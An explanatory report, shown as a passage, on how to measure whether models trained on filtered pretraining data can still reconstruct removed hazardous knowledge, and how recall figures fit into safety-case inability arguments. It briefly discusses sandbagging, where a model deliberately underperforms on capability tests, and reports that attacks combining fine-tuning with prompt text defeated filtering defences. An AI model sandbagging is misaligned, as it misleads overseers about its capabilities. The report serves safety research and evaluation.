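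### A map of the components

A developer could start before training by asking experts in the hazard to list the pieces of knowledge that the capability needs, then having auditors search the filtered corpus for each piece. In the cousins example, the list has five facts and two rules, and the auditors would find all five facts still in the corpus. They would also record which pieces appear in the same document, since Balesni and colleagues found that models combine facts more easily when they appear together.

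A component map shows which pieces are available to a model, and making one takes expert time and searching instead of computing power. It can't show whether a model will combine the pieces, and it misses any derivation the experts did not think of. Even in a few Harry Potter novels, the automated search by Wang and colleagues found only about half of the valid chains of supporting facts for one of their models. For a real hazard, the map would also be sensitive, so outsiders would have trouble checking it. None of the filtering studies described so far includes a component map, so this design is still a proposal.

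### Derivable and contingent questions

Another design splits the test questions into those whose answers can be derived from the documents left in the corpus and those about contingent facts that nobody could work out. Hazardous documents that the filter missed should raise a model's score on both kinds, whereas composition should raise it only on the derivable ones. If a filtered model scored 40% on derivable questions and 26% on contingent ones, where guessing would score 25%, composition would be the more likely explanation.

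Researchers have made similar splits for other purposes. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) sorts 24 benchmarks by whether they mainly require recall or reasoning, and warns that many require both. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) uses a medical test in which experts had labelled 1,861 questions as reasoning and 589 as knowledge. A classifier then labelled 32.8% of the questions in other medical tests as reasoning. As a check, a medical expert labelled 100 of these questions without seeing the classifier's answers.

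Neither split would work for a filter, because whether a question is derivable depends on the corpus. An unfiltered model can recall that Ada and Tomas are cousins, but a filtered model has to derive it. A question about Tomas's age next March takes some reasoning, but nobody can answer it without knowing his birthday. Experts would therefore have to label the questions using a component map.

This takes a lot of time but no extra training. The main danger is that derivable facts are also easier to guess and more likely to be mentioned in passing in ordinary documents. Researchers could reduce the first problem by matching the two groups of facts on how well a model does when it sees only the answer options. The second is harder to fix because document filters tend to miss passing mentions.

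### Science invented for the test

Researchers can invent a small scientific field, scatter its observations through the training corpus, leave out its main law, and then ask the model for the law. Because the field is made up, the model can't have learned the law from a document that the filter missed. The experiments with hidden cities did this on a small scale, but they planted single facts in fine-tuning data rather than a connected science in a pretraining corpus. Adding the documents to a training run that a developer has already planned would cost little.

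*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Dong Zhang, July 2026) reports a related test that gives models the observations in the prompt. Zhang described worlds with unfamiliar physics to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so a block under a steady pull reaches full speed at once and stops when the pull ends. The models read 12 everyday observations and had to find the rules without using words such as "inertia". They then restated the rules precisely and predicted what would happen in new situations.

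Each model had five attempts, and 6 of the 15 attempts passed every stage. This pass rate understates how often the models found the missing law, because they found it in 11 attempts. GPT-5.5 found it and predicted correctly all five times, but three of its attempts failed because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised, which would not matter to someone who wanted the law. Gemini found it only once and otherwise used ordinary physics.

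The models also passed 6 of 15 attempts in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics, but none in a world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. In the shrinking world, they nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated its size with real-world formulas.

An invented science that contradicts real science makes the test harder than the problem it stands for, because the conclusions that a filter removes agree with the rest of the corpus. A better test would add something new that is compatible with known science, such as an imaginary mineral that obeys ordinary chemistry. How the clues are presented also matters, since thousands of near-identical clues would probably exaggerate leakage, while facts that appear only in an artificial format could hide it. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial experiments can produce this latter kind of false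 failure.

### Multi-step questions about removed facts

Research on unlearning offers ready-made tests that need no new training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, from August 2026, builds questions in six logical forms around facts that a model was supposed to forget. Some require following a chain of facts, some require ruling out alternatives until one is left, and some require reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not happen. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and other model-based checks discarded those that skipped a step or had several possible answers.

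The benchmark measures forgetting as the share of its earlier accuracy that a model loses. It covers six unlearning methods and three models, and the results depend heavily on the form of the question. After unlearning with one method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 59% of its accuracy on direct questions and 63.5% on chains, but only 27.6% on backward reasoning. With another method, its accuracy on backward reasoning rose. A test with only direct questions could miss much of what a model can still work out.

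Simple tricks, such as sampling from the model's possible answers instead of always taking the most probable one, also brought back some of the forgotten answers. After gradient ascent, sampling recovered 42.4% of the forgotten answers to direct questions and 56.3% of those to multi-step questions.

However, most of these questions are poorly suited to testing a filter because they use the removed fact as a step toward the answer. In one example, the model has to name the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship, without any mention of France. The removed fact is his French citizenship. If the model says Europe, it may still have that fact in its weights, or it may have guessed from a French-sounding name. To test a filter, the removed fact should be the answer, which the model has to infer from other facts. Researchers could reverse the questions and put them to a filtered model, but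 the benchmark has so far been used only to test unlearned models on explicit facts in English.

### Hidden and absent knowledge

A model that fails a question may still have the answer in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a test for this. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could not teach the model the test answers, so any it recovered must have stayed in the weights.

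For facts the model had learned in pretraining, retraining after any of the three unlearning methods brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. So most of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

On a filtered model, this test would mainly detect missed documents. If training on some of the removed facts brought back others that are independent of them, those others must have been in the model's training data. The test can't measure composition directly, because facts that can be derived from others are not independent of them, and training on some can teach the model the rest. For the same reason, Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover capabilities such as programming, which are hard to split into unrelated halves. They also had to drop overlapping questions from the WMDP benchmark.

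Small recoveries are weak evidence of leakage. A model trained on invented birth years it had never seen before scored 31.2% on other people's birth years, where guessing gives 25%. That was the best result from several training settings, and the margin of error was up to 5.5 points. The test requires a search over training settings, but this still takes far less compute than pretraining.

Skills need a different approach. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied how chess models learn to answer a check, which is an attack on the king. Some of the models saw replies to check in their training games but were not trained to predict them. Others learned the skill and then unlearned it by gradient ascent. After 12 steps of further training that included no replies to check, the unlearned models again strongly preferred legal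 escapes to moves that left the king under attack, while the models that had never trained on the skill barely changed.

The researchers also measured how quickly models not trained on the skill learned it once they were trained on it. Fast learning could mean that a model learns everything fast, so they taught the same models a scrambled version of the rule. Models trained from scratch took about equally long to learn either version, but these models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled one. These models evidently had a head start on the true rule, which they must have picked up from the rest of their training and which an ordinary test score could miss.

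### Tracing an answer to its documents

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a given document had been missing from its training data. If the most influential documents state the answer, the filter missed them. If they are textbooks that supply separate pieces of the answer, it is more likely that the model combined those pieces.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried this on Cohere's 7-billion- and 35-billion-parameter models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. For simple mathematical problems, it almost never did, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents often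 demonstrated the method instead, for example with code for calculating a slope. If a model reconstructs hazardous information, the most influential documents might likewise demonstrate a method without containing the answer.

Ranking the full training data for a single question takes about as much compute as pretraining, which is why the study used a sample. A developer who also used a sample could miss the one hazardous document that mattered.

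The methods that need less compute are also inaccurate. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with the results of retraining a small model 400 times. A method that retraces the whole training run had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC, the approximation that Ruis and colleagues used.

Attribution is even harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When a single document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Changes to the calculation raised the recall of several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, but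 repetition may remain a problem for measuring compositional leakage, because benign components are the kind of knowledge that textbooks repeat.

These methods also assume that the effect of removing a group of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one, which can fail when a model combines facts from several documents. The documents imply in two separate ways that Ada and Tomas are cousins, so removing any one document changes nothing. Every document could therefore score near zero even though the model needs some of them. The only sure check is to retrain the model without the whole group.

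Quirke and colleagues ran such a check on a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues, after fine-tuning it mostly on the kind of text the filter had removed. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that scored highest raised the model's loss on the biology test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The high-scoring text clearly mattered, but much of it dealt directly with the subject, so the check doesn't show that the method can find scattered components.

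### Training with and without the components

The most direct design is to remove the benign components as well as the hazardous documents and train another model on what is left. Maiwald and colleagues did this for proteins by removing the relatives of viruses. The nearest equivalent for other kinds of data is the chess study.

Marosi and Antal trained some models only on chess games without checks, and used a chess program to confirm that the games contained none. Few text filters could be this thorough. When these models then faced the first check in a new game, they ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. However, the filtered models had not fully learned the rule that a player must get out of check. When the only legal reply was to block the attack, the smallest filtered model assigned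 only 39% of its probability to legal moves.

To find out where such knowledge came from, the researchers trained small models on all, some or none of the replies to check. They left out the moves in related positions, where a careless move would expose the king. This reduced the estimated contribution of the rest of the corpus by 63%. As a control, they left out a random 28.7% or 15.7% of positions instead, which reduced the estimate by 33% or 19%, respectively. The related positions evidently mattered, but part of the 63% reduction may have occurred because the models had less chess to learn from.

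### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A developer trains three models that differ only in their training data and gives each the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the removed subject.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 62% |
| Hazardous documents filtered out | 34% |
| Hazardous documents and benign components removed | 27% |
| Guessing | 25% |

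The estimated leakage is the difference between the second and third models' scores, 34 − 27 = 7 points. The unfiltered model beats guessing by 62 − 25 = 37 points, so leakage accounts for 7/37, or about 19%, of that margin.

The standard error of the difference is

√(0.34 × 0.66/1000 + 0.27 × 0.73/1000) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, roughly 3 to 11 points. As a share of the unfiltered model's margin, that is between 8% and 30%. The third model is still 2 points above guessing, which could be noise, missed documents, test-taking tricks or components that nobody mapped.

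This formula treats the two scores as independent. Because both models answer the same questions, the developer can get a narrower interval by counting the questions that only one model gets right. If there are 150 questions that only the filtered model gets right and 80 that only the third model gets right, the interval shrinks to about 4 to 10 points.

Neither interval accounts for random variation between training runs. If repeated runs on the same data typically differed from their average by 1.5 points, the first interval would widen to about 1 to 13 points. The developer would need to train each model several times to measure this variation.

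Small amounts of leakage are hard to detect. At these scores, the first formula gives an error margin of one point only with about 16,000 questions. The robust version of the WMDP biology test has 868, which gives a margin of more than 4 points.

### Removing unrelated science as a control

The third model's training data also lacks a lot of science, which could lower its score even if the filtered model never combined anything. It might understand technical language less well or be worse at ruling out implausible answers. The developer should therefore train a fourth model, removing the hazardous documents and, instead of the component documents, an equal amount of unrelated science. If the components came from cell biology textbooks, this control could omit geology and astronomy textbooks of the same length and difficulty. The developer would fill the gaps in the third and fourth models'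 corpora with the same replacement text.

If the control scores 33%, the general loss of scientific text explains one of the 7 points, and the leakage estimate falls to 6. If it scores 28%, the estimate falls to one point, and there is little evidence of leakage. Removing random web pages would be a weaker control because it would leave the model's scientific training data almost intact.

Even with this control, the estimate can be too high. The removed textbooks may contain a few hazardous sentences, although filtering them token by token beforehand would help. The components may also have helped the filtered model understand hazardous documents that the filter missed. In that case, removing the components would lower the score even if the model had not reconstructed anything.

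If an incomplete component map leaves even one derivation in the training data, the third model can still reach the conclusion, and subtracting its score makes the leakage estimate too low.

Cost is the main obstacle, since the design takes at least four pretraining runs. Results from small models can sometimes predict results from large ones. Marosi and Antal used models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on web text, to predict how much withholding data would delay the learning of six skills in a 7-billion-parameter model, and their errors were fairly small. But those were simple skills, such as grammatical agreement and knowing capital cities. Small models are poor at combining separate facts, so tests on them would probably underestimate leakage that depends on combining facts.

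### Rising levels of help

The developer should repeat the measurement with three levels of help. At the first, the models answer immediately. At the second, they can reason in writing, and at the third, they can also consult general reference works that have passed the same filter. Unlike the abstracts in the open-book test, these works contain the pieces but not the answers. The table continues the illustrative example.

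| Help | Unfiltered | Filtered | Components removed | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62% | 34% | 27% | 7 points |
| Written reasoning | 68% | 49% | 31% | 18 points |
| Reference works | 74% | 63% | 60% | 3 points |

Written reasoning raises the filtered model's score a lot because the model has the pieces and can join them one at a time. It helps the third model less because that model lacks the pieces.

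In the last row, the filtered model scores 38 points above guessing, so the small difference does not mean that leakage has almost disappeared. The reference works contain the components that the third model was missing, so subtracting its score no longer measures how much composition contributes. At this level, the developer should give the filtered models two sets of reference works, one with the chapters on the components and one without.

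A low score at one level is not evidence of a low score at the next. The models Balesni and colleagues studied could usually combine two invented facts when they wrote out the steps, but a developer who had tested them only on immediate answers would have concluded that they couldn't.

The test should also record how often a model is confidently wrong. In the world where force is proportional to speed, the models made mistakes in their rules or predictions in six attempts. When Dong Zhang asked them to review their own work, they reported no error in five of the six. Reconstructions are less useful than the score suggests to a user who can't check them, although an expert may still be able to pick out the correct ones.

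### Stronger models on the same corpus

A stronger model trained on the same filtered documents has the same components but may be better at combining them. The chess models trained without checks show this on a small scale. Marosi and Antal tested them on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, which were king moves or other quiet moves. The move that was legal in the first position was illegal in the second, and vice versa. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and a model 17 times larger did so in 78%. Models trained on all games did so in 93% to 97%.

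A score near chance also gives little idea of how close a model is to acquiring a skill. The researchers looked at 207 cases in which a model scored close to the minimum on a withheld skill and then started training on it. They compared pairs of these cases to see whether the starting score predicted which model would need less data. The prediction was right 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A measure of the model's general progress, based on how well an unfiltered model performs at the same stage, was right 85% of the time.

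The researchers kept a model with 7 billion parameters from training on the capitals of countries. Just under halfway to the last checkpoint they tested, the model needed 15% as much data to learn the capitals as a model starting from scratch. At the last checkpoint, it needed 1.8%. A second run gave similar figures.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models still widened as the models improved, which Rathi and Radford also found, so a widening gap can't replace a new test. The developer has to measure leakage again for each stronger model, even if the corpus hasn't changed.

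## What a recall figure can contribute to an inability argument

A developer who has measured a filter's recall and tested the filtered model still has to explain why the results mean the model is safe to release. Other industries write such explanations as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

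### Claims, evidence and assumptions

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, and the objectives define "safe enough". The arguments are the reasons the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The scope allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

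Buhl and colleagues say that reviewers should presume a system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. They also say that a safety case has to be about outcomes, so it isn't enough to show that the developer followed good procedures. A developer who reports that the filter caught 99% of the hazardous documents has described a procedure, and still has to show how that figure supports a claim about outcomes, such as that the model cannot help a novice make a weapon.

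Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to make such connections, using cyberattacks as their example. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Sometimes they split a claim into parts, which assumes that the parts cover the whole claim. They also replace some claims with similar ones that are easier to test, such as replacing "the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" with "the model fails this set of exercises". This assumes that the replacement is close enough to the original. They include each assumption in the case as a separate claim so that reviewers can challenge it.

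They also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that abilities can interact, so separate test scores may not reveal everything a system can do. Compositional leakage is a similar problem for a claim based on recall.

### What an inability argument must show

An inability argument has to hold even if someone removes every safeguard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the developer needs to establish. A red team, meaning experts who play the attacker, lists the strategies that could lead to the harm, then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage to carry them out. The model has to fail these tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it to do them, and the developer has to show that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability. The model also has to stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and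 the red team has to be about as good at finding strategies as real attackers.

Clymer and colleagues recognise that a model could work out missing knowledge later. In their example, a model that can't help with a biological weapon keeps learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it didn't know. They recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by testing the model on component tasks and easier versions of the full task. If the model fails even those, a modest improvement is less likely to make it dangerous.

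The template by Goemans and colleagues sets the pass mark so that a non-expert with the model should perform worse than someone from the next skill level up. Testers estimate both levels from how people perform with internet search alone. To account for sophisticated attackers, testers should also give the model tools such as a web browser and fine-tune it on relevant data. Most filtering studies measured their models with multiple-choice tests and no tools, which falls well short of this standard.

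### From 99% recall to inability

A developer might argue that a model lacks a capability because the filter caught 99% of the hazardous documents in a test. This argument needs at least seven premises.

| Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The test documents are typical of the hazardous documents in the corpus. | Weak. Published tests relied mostly on synthetic text or scientific papers. |
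| The hazardous documents that the filter missed teach the model too little to matter. | Doubtful. Small models learned a noticeable amount of Spanish from 1% of the Spanish stories. |
| The documents that the filter kept contain no important hazardous passages. | Evidence against it from medicine, where filtering individual tokens removed far more capability. |
| The model cannot build the capability from benign components. | Open. Small text models showed little sign of doing so, but protein models showed more, and newer language models combine facts much better. |
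| Nobody supplies the missing knowledge through a prompt, a search or further training. | False for models with public weights. A company that hosts its model can control this in part. |
| The developer's definition of "hazardous" covers every route to the harm. | Little published evidence. It depends on the experts who wrote the definition. |
| All of this stays true while the model is in use. | A company can retest a model it hosts, but cannot recall public weights. |

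The recall figure bears directly on only the first two premises, and even a recall of 100% would leave the other five as uncertain as before. Even for the first two, the figure is not enough on its own, because the test documents also have to be representative. To get a representative set, the developer would have to label a random sample of the corpus. In a corpus of 410 million documents with 200,000 hazardous ones, experts would have to read about 615,000 documents to find 300 hazardous ones.

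The evidence on missed documents is also more mixed than the Spanish result suggests. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can still work when some text is wrongly labelled, if the developer uses enough computing power for pretraining. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, so a recall of 99% might be enough for one model and too low for a larger successor.

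Advocates and critics of filtering sometimes treat the premise about benign components as obvious. *Position* (2026), which warns that governments could use safety techniques for censorship, asserts that a model can't generate information absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the study by O'Brien and colleagues, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

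Both statements are reasonable for contingent knowledge, such as Tomas's birthday, but wrong as general rules, because models have named hidden cities that no training document identified and proved theorems nobody had proved before.

Casper is also the first author of *Open Technical Problems*, which is much more cautious and leaves open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data. It cites the hidden-city experiments among its reasons for asking, and says that no existing theory can predict which capabilities will emerge from a given corpus. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes the same gap and says it makes it hard for developers to choose safeguards in advance based on their expected effectiveness. Reviewers are supposed to presume that the system is unsafe, so a developer can't treat the premise as a harmless assumption while the question is open.

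### The strongest version of the argument

Recall is more useful in a narrower argument about contingent facts:

1. Every known route to the harm requires at least one fact from a short list.
2. The remaining documents do not reveal those facts or narrow them down to a few possibilities.
3. Few or no documents that state the facts remain in the corpus.
4. The filtered model does not produce the facts in direct tests at a stated level of help, even after testers have tried hard to draw them out.
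5. Users will get no more help than that until the developer reviews the case.

If all five claims hold, the model probably can't guide anyone through any of those routes from start to finish under those conditions. The recall figure supports only claim 3, and how strongly it does depends on how many documents state each fact.

Suppose five documents give Tomas's birthday and the filter has a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If 300 documents give the birthday, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A recall of 99% is therefore good evidence that the filter has removed an obscure fact, but almost no evidence that it has removed a fact that many documents repeat. For a short list of facts, the developer should also search the filtered corpus for each one.

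This evidence makes a failed test more convincing. A model may fail because it lacks the fact or because the testers didn't draw it out. Suppose the test misses a fact that the model knows one time in ten, while a model without the fact always fails. For an unfiltered model, the developer might start with a 60% chance that it knows the birthday. After a failed test, the chance is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 13%.

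If only five documents gave the birthday and the developer has filtered them, the starting chance is at most about 5%, assuming that one surviving copy is enough for the model to learn it. After a failed test, this falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

These numbers are made up, but they show why recall and direct tests are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Recall would be much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know Ada and Tomas are cousins, because the model could derive that fact. If the chance that the model knows it were still 60% before the direct test, failing the test would lower that chance only to 13%.

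The same reasoning applies to sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Goemans and colleagues treat it as a hypothetical problem, and their main check is fine-tuning. Good evidence that the model never learned a fact would be a useful second check, because it would also be evidence that the model isn't withholding that fact.

The calculation assumes that the filter and the test fail for unrelated reasons. If the developer built both from the same list of hazards, the 0.5% could be far too low.

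Clymer and colleagues also rate how strong different safety arguments could be and how well they would apply to more capable systems. Tests of dangerous capabilities can provide strong evidence, but they expect this argument to fail as systems improve, because a very capable system will have the capabilities being tested for. They rate the maximum strength of an argument based on removing dangerous facts, by filtering or unlearning, as weak to moderate. They say developers must combine it with other arguments, because many harmful strategies don't depend on specific facts, but they expect it to apply even to very capable systems. In their example, some cyberattacks may be impossible without knowing certain details of the target server's operating system, which are contingent and so can't be worked out by better reasoning alone.

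They list fact removal among control arguments, which rely on restrictions that the developer maintains. They expect the developer to keep checking whether the model has relearned the facts. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead groups filtering with unlearning as a way of limiting a model's capabilities. The difference matters for models with public weights, because a developer can't keep making that check after releasing the weights.

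Claims 1 and 2 are the hardest to support, because the developer must show that no route to the harm avoids the listed facts and that no derivation leads to them. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, and that reviewers weigh it against the safety case. For a filtered model, these experts could be paid to look for a route that doesn't need the listed facts, or a derivation of one of them. If they failed after a serious effort, both claims would be more credible, though still not certain.

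### The dispute over filtering's value

Supporters of filtering usually compare it with safeguards added after training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, because a user can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective as later defences at preventing harmful fine-tuning, though it may also reduce useful capabilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), work on pretraining data can also produce strong safeguards, but the experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error.

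The comparison does favour filtering as a basis for inability claims. A model that only refuses to answer still has the knowledge, so an inability argument for it fails. But the fine-tuning experiments measure how hard it is to restore removed knowledge by training on it, not how much of it the model can work out from what it kept. A tenfold increase in the difficulty of retraining also falls far short of inability.

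Critics doubt that filtering can be precise enough for a strong model. If much of a capability comes from the surrounding science, removing only the documents about weapons may have little effect. Removing the science as well could make the model much less useful to biologists and chemists.

The published results fit this worry only partly. Filters seem to work better on broad fields than on narrow topics. *Open Technical Problems* mentions a 2025 study in which Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues removed much of their models' knowledge of hazardous biology with little loss elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell why the results differ, because model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often omit how much data the filter removed.

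A company that hosts its own models could make a broad filter less of a hindrance to scientists by offering the filtered model to the public and training a copy further for registered scientists. This would not help with open-weight models, because the scientists' version could not be made public.

Other critics expect strong models to reconstruct what the filter removed. When O'Brien announced the study on LessWrong in 2025, a commenter asked whether the researchers had tried approaching the forbidden subject indirectly, so that the model would have to work from general physics and chemistry. The commenter thought the only sure protection would be to remove those sciences or weaken the model's reasoning, but conceded that language models might never manage such reconstructions, since they had been poor at innovation so far. Models have since become much better at innovation, at least in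 mathematics, which weakens the concession. No one has yet tested the objection on a strong filtered model with time to reason in writing.

The objection about search is that a model that can search the web doesn't need to remember or reconstruct a document it can find there. O'Brien and colleagues replied that a person could run the same search without the model.

O'Brien now considers that reply a mistake, made because chatbots were the usual way to use a model in the summer of 2025. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was running Claude agents around the clock to automate experiments, and found them a huge help despite already knowing how to code. Having access to the same information evidently doesn't give a person the same ability to use it. O'Brien also reports that none of the defences in the original study withstood an attack that combined further training with relevant text in the prompt.

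Even where the reply still holds, it supports a claim of low added risk rather than inability. If a novice can do just as well with a search engine, the model would satisfy the comparison that Goemans and colleagues propose, even if it were fully capable of the harmful task. A developer who relies on the reply should say that the model gives little extra help, and should test this with human participants.

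How much the search objection matters depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its model can monitor what the model retrieves and block dangerous uses. If that monitoring were reliable, the company would have less need of filtering. Users of an open-weight model can switch the monitoring off, so filtering is one of the few protections that remain. But those users can also connect the model to any search tool or train it on whatever they like. Filtering is therefore most valuable for open-weight models. Their developers would most like to make the full inability argument, but it is also hardest for them to make because they are least able to limit how much help users get.

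### What developers disclose

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, August 2026) lists five safeguards: filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. In its scheme, the evaluations inform the decision to release a model. This division of work is sensible because filtering changes what a model learns in training, while evaluations measure what it can do.

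Developers have published little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in a 2025 summary of their study that some companies mentioned filtering for safety, but none described the method, how much data it removed or how much it changed the model's capabilities. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies keep such details private for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. Anthropic published its classifier's scores, but for a research experiment rather than as part of the case for releasing a model.

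OpenAI based its safety claim for gpt-oss on more than the filter. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI also fine-tuned versions of the model to behave as an attacker would want, and reported that these versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability. This is close to what Clymer and colleagues ask for, because it tests for the capability after someone has tried to bring it out.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class whose weights it planned to publish by early November. Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the pretraining corpus and from later training tasks, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) gives capability test results but no recall figure. When asked to find and exploit software vulnerabilities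 in a controlled environment, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures.

This is the right kind of comparison for a safety case, and it involves a far larger model than any of the published filtering experiments. The measures raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered version's score and still did better than its predecessor. O'Brien calls the results pretty weak. The results don't show whether the remaining skill came from missed documents or from ordinary programming knowledge, though a model that is good at writing and debugging code could plausibly work out a lot about how code fails.

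Moonshot could not have made an inability argument from these scores, however many cyber documents its filter caught. It made the more modest claim that it aimed not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. To support that claim, it would need to compare Kimi with the most capable models already available, and its filter's recall would hardly matter.
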